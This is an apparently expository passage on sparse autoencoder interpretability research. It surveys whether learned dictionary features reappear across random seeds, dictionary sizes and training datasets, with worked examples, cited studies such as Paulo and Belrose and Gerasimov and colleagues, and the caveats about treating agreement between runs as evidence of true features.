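A second result is that the dictionary can safely omit a feature that varies widely while each latent is inactive. It can't cleanly omit "labrador" if it contains "dog", because the reconstruction improves when the "dog" latent takes on some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. This is the hedging that Chanin and colleagues observed. A stronger sparsity penalty lets the dictionary safely omit more features.

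The theory also explains the opposed pairs among dense latents. If the data vary along a single line, an optimal dictionary needs one latent when the feature is active less than half the time and two opposed latents when it is active more often. It never needs a third, even if some values form a separate cluster. In more dimensions, latents can keep splitting as the dictionary grows, until every direction in the data has its own. This is because representing a vector with two active latents always gives a higher loss than using one that points straight at it.

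Dorrell checked the rule for pairs on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. None of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule on text like the SAE's training data. Some pairs broke it on code and on French and German text, so the rule is not trivially true. Real encoders and other sparsity rules may behave differently. An optimal dictionary must meet the conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is optimal. The conditions do imply that a dictionary can lack a feature that the model represents. For example, the sparsity penalty alone can explain why a dictionary has latents for many dog breeds and none for dogs in general, even if the model represents "dog" as a feature of its own.

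## Whether the same features return with another seed, dictionary size or dataset

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features, but they can train another dictionary and check whether it contains the same directions. They change something that should make no difference if the features belong to the model, such as the random seed that sets the starting directions, the number of latents or the training text. Riggs compared two dictionaries this way in 2023, and a more recent study compared 96.

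### Matching directions between dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 52 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 52 in another. Before comparing dictionaries, researchers have to pair their latents, usually by decoder direction. If they match each direction in dictionary A to the direction in dictionary B with the highest cosine similarity, several directions in A can have the same match. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds a one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity.

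Suppose each dictionary has two directions, with these cosine similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

By maximum cosine similarity, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁, so both seem to return. One-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, because their similarities add up to 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the other pairing. a₂ then has a similarity of only 0.3 to its match, so it counts as missing. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) prefers a rule that accepts a pair only if each direction is the other's closest match. This rule also rejects a₂, because its closest match, b₁, is closer to a₁.

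Most studies count a match when the cosine reaches 0.7, which random directions almost never do. The best match for a given direction among N random directions in d dimensions is roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

For 16,384 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, this gives a chance level of 0.16, which is a slight overestimate. The chance level for real dictionaries is higher, because activation vectors aren't spread evenly through the stream and the learned directions concentrate in the parts where those vectors vary. For example, if two random dictionaries shared the same 50 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 is still somewhat above that, but it accepts directions up to 46 degrees apart.

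### How much two training runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their seed. Paulo and Belrose ran the one-to-one assignment separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both assignments matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

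They called the other latents orphans, and training more dictionaries didn't find counterparts for all of them. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share was still falling slowly as seeds were added, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many orphans were still interpretable, with good detection scores, although latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The algorithm paired it with a latent from the other run that had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair as an illustration, but it shows that one run can miss features that another finds.

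Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Agreement is highest for very small dictionaries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five runs of an SAE with 15 latents shared 93.3% of their features on average.

Dictionaries trained from the same seed can't show whether features return with another seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite used the same seed, so features that match across two of those dictionaries may be similar partly because of the shared seed.

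The amount of training data also matters, even when reconstruction is good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2.2% of its latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% did. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28.4% and 47.3%.

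These percentages may overstate the agreement between seeds. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs of matched latents, both latents have the same index number in their dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random directions.

### Features that return nearly always or nearly never

A researcher can't tell from an overall percentage whether to trust a particular feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured reliability feature by feature in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. The runs used the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they computed a reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of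 at least 0.7 to that feature.

The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of features were "stable", meaning they returned in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were "unstable", meaning they returned in at most 5%. Replacing maximum cosine similarity with a one-to-one assignment hardly changed which features matched.

The average of 0.75 is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the GPT-2 dictionaries were half the size, came from a different model and part of the network, and had to agree only in their decoder directions.

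The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to be about spelling. Among features with good explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. One unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

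To measure how much each group matters, the researchers then removed N stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, 4N unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, but removing four times as many more than makes up for this. Removing them changed explained variance only slightly and the model's next-token loss modestly, while removing the stable features worsened both much more. This is good evidence that stable features account for most of what the dictionary captures. But both measures are averages, which rare features barely affect, so some unstable features may still matter.

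Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable features. Their share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made more difference, as these results for the same layer show:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
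| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 11.8% | 50% |

The ReLU SAE had the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. Between 0.5% and 4.2% of features were unstable in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 47% in one large dictionary for Pythia-160M.

A researcher who trains several SAEs can combine their features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The training made some of its features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

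### How a plane can be stable when its axes are not

Two runs can find the same structure but represent it with different directions. Suppose some activation vectors are spread evenly in all directions within a plane. Since coefficients can't be negative, a dictionary needs at least three directions to reach every point. One run might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

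Both dictionaries can reconstruct every vector in the plane perfectly with at most two active latents. For the vector (1, 0), one dictionary uses its latent at 0 degrees and the other uses its latents at 60 and 300 degrees, each with a coefficient of 1. Neither dictionary is better on average over the whole circle. But their closest directions are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them counts as a match even though both runs found the same plane.

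Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They built 32-dimensional vectors from 100 features, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane had an average reappearance rate of about 0.25.

A linear classifier was trained to look for the same effect in GPT-2 by recognising unstable features from their decoder directions. It worked nearly as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score of about 0.7. Labelling every feature unstable would give only about 0.2. The unstable features of different runs must therefore point into similar parts of the residual stream.

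Those parts are large, however. The unstable features filled an estimated 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, by a measure called effective rank. The researchers also found that the main subspace of one run's unstable features fitted another run's unstable features about as well as its own. This is weaker evidence than the classifier, since even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average direction. They don't claim that a shared subspace explains every unstable feature.

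### Dictionary size and splitting

Features also change when researchers train a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents: one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

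To test completeness, they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. Latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's squared error rose from 2.70 where this latent was inactive to 3.29 where it was active, while the larger dictionary's rose half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

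"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be split into simpler ones by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. For example, it rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the meta-SAE latents that make up an original latent, GPT-4o mini picked the right original out of five 73% of the time.

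A large dictionary would contain such combinations because they allow sparser activations. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes separately, but a blue square then activates two of them. In a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one.

There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, since adding latents improved them, but the argument that latents are not atomic is less conclusive. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, while the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5%. The meta-SAE's directions are therefore clearly related to the decoder directions, but they leave much of each one unexplained. A model could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for science and fame. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical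 units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, whose uniqueness theorem gives some hope of a single true set of features, have a theory of why dictionaries would differ even if such a set exists. They assume that activation vectors are sparse sums of M true features, which they call atomic, with at most K active at once. They rank the features by prevalence, so that p₁ is the share of inputs on which the most common one is active. For a dictionary with m latents, they add up the prevalences of all the features ranked below m:

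T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

According to their recovery principle, the dictionary contains a close match for every feature i with

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on how close the match has to be, but not on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers rarer features as well as the common ones. Some features in a small dictionary should therefore also appear in every larger one.

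The theorem has several assumptions:

- Every activation vector is exactly a sparse sum of the features, and their directions are distinct enough for the coefficients to be recoverable.
- The dictionary allows K latents to be active, the same number as there are active features.
- No feature always occurs together with another.
- The coefficients of active features vary freely.
- Training brings the reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible value.

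The guarantee covers few features. Suppose prevalence falls with the square of a feature's rank, so that the tenth feature is a hundred times rarer than the first. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds only for about the first √(m/C) features. Even with C = 1, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to contain only about the first 64 features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share, and Peng and colleagues think a stronger theorem may be possible.

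They also prove a version for parent and child features, which break the assumption that no feature always accompanies another. Suppose "pet" is active whenever "dog" or "cat" is. A dictionary with one latent learns a mixture of all three features. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither responds to pets in general. With three, it can have a latent for each feature. On this account, a general feature that splits as a dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further.

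This seems to contradict Dorrell's result that no optimal dictionary has separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" that are active together. But that result is for dictionaries with an L1 penalty on every coefficient, while Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active latents.

### Tests across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors of 90 million texts.

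About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one (72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the other). Matching latents by their activations instead of their directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. So most features of a small dictionary also appear in larger ones, contrary to the idea that features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. But the 70% is only about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result is little evidence of whether the other 98% are reliable.

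They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the median overlap was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similarity between the texts can't explain all of the overlap between the SAEs.

A general feature sometimes disappeared and returned as the dictionary grew. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, the best latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, this fell to 24%, and a separate latent covered "ab". With 131,072 latents, the general latent was active on 95% of the "ab" words, and there was still a separate latent for "ab".

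The drop at middle sizes disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones. This suggests that the splitting came from having too few active latents rather than too large a dictionary. Having too few active latents may also help explain the combined latents that Leask and colleagues found, since their GPT-2 dictionaries had only about 35 to 44 active latents per token at every size.

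In GPT-2, dictionaries trained with different seeds agreed less as TopK's limit on active latents rose from 32 to 80, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend. This complicates the explanation above, because runs should agree more if additional active latents bring dictionaries closer to a single true set of features. Perhaps the additional latents go to rare features that each run represents differently, but nobody has shown this.

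Embedding models may also behave differently from residual streams, where each vector describes one token in its context. Peng and colleagues say the natural next test is on residual streams. Until someone runs it, their figures are encouraging evidence for a theory of features in general, but they don't measure how reliable a language model's residual-stream features are.

The choice of training text can also affect agreement between seeds. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), training SAEs on text generated by the language model itself made their features more consistent across seeds.

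### Consistent dictionary learning

Choi and colleagues tried to make separate runs agree by changing how training computes the coefficients. Since they suspect that the encoder's errors harm the dictionary, their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each batch of activation vectors, it does the following:

1. Search for the best nonnegative coefficients for each vector under the current dictionary, using an L1 penalty to keep most of them at zero.
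2. Keep the latents that this search selected, and fit their coefficients again without the penalty. This removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
3. Hold the coefficients fixed and adjust the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty when two latents active on the same vector have very similar directions.

ConSDL was compared with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with three seeds for each setting. Dictionary consistency is the average cosine between matched directions from different runs, and coefficient consistency is the correlation between the coefficients of matched latents. ConSDL scored 0.84 on dictionary consistency and 0.78 on coefficient consistency. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for the six SAEs, which implies averages of about 0.71 and 0.57. The gains over the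 best SAE on each measure were only 1.9% and 13.3%, but no single SAE did well on both.

On Pythia-160M, searching for coefficients without refitting them left 9,767 of the dictionary's 12,288 latents dead and gave a dictionary consistency of only 0.29. Refitting the coefficients raised consistency to 0.84, but about 3,200 latents were near-copies of others. Adding the similarity penalty removed the copies and lowered consistency slightly, to 0.81. A consistency score can thus be high partly because the dictionary contains duplicates, so researchers should count those too.

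ConSDL did about as well as the SAEs in sparse probing, but it takes longer to train. Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

### When agreement misleads

A training method can raise agreement by using fewer latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-70M. Among live latents, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the dictionary they examined most closely. The number of shared features still rose, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, though they didn't train one.

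Runs can also agree because they share a bias. Principal component analysis is the extreme case, because it has no random start and so returns the same directions every time on the same data. Peng and colleagues found that few of these directions reappear on different data.

Absorption can produce the same kind of agreement in sparse autoencoders. In the simplified example of the word "short", the merged latent points halfway between the directions for "starts with S" and for the word itself. Every run that finds this solution learns the same latent, so the cosine between runs is 1, but the latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with the feature it seems to represent.

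On Choi and colleagues' artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using agreement as a guide when the true features are unknown. But the artificial features occurred independently of one another, so there were no parent and child features to cause absorption. Choi and colleagues also say that agreement between runs doesn't establish that the true directions were recovered.

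Two methods can each find the same features on repeated runs and still find different features from each other. On Pythia-160M, a ReLU SAE had one latent for baseball, while ConSDL had several, for team names, pitching and field positions. Repeating either method with new seeds can't show which set of latents is closer to the features the model uses.

A feature can be real even if it doesn't return in another run. Suppose a model has 40,000 rare features that would each reduce the reconstruction error equally, and a dictionary has 10,000 latents left for them. If each run learns 10,000 of these features at random, any two runs will have only about a quarter of their features in common, even though all of the features are real.

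Comparing directions also doesn't measure what the features do. In Li's experiments on vision models, many matched pairs contained features that did not have similar effects on the output when removed. Li recommends reporting how many pairs have similar effects alongside how many have a high cosine.
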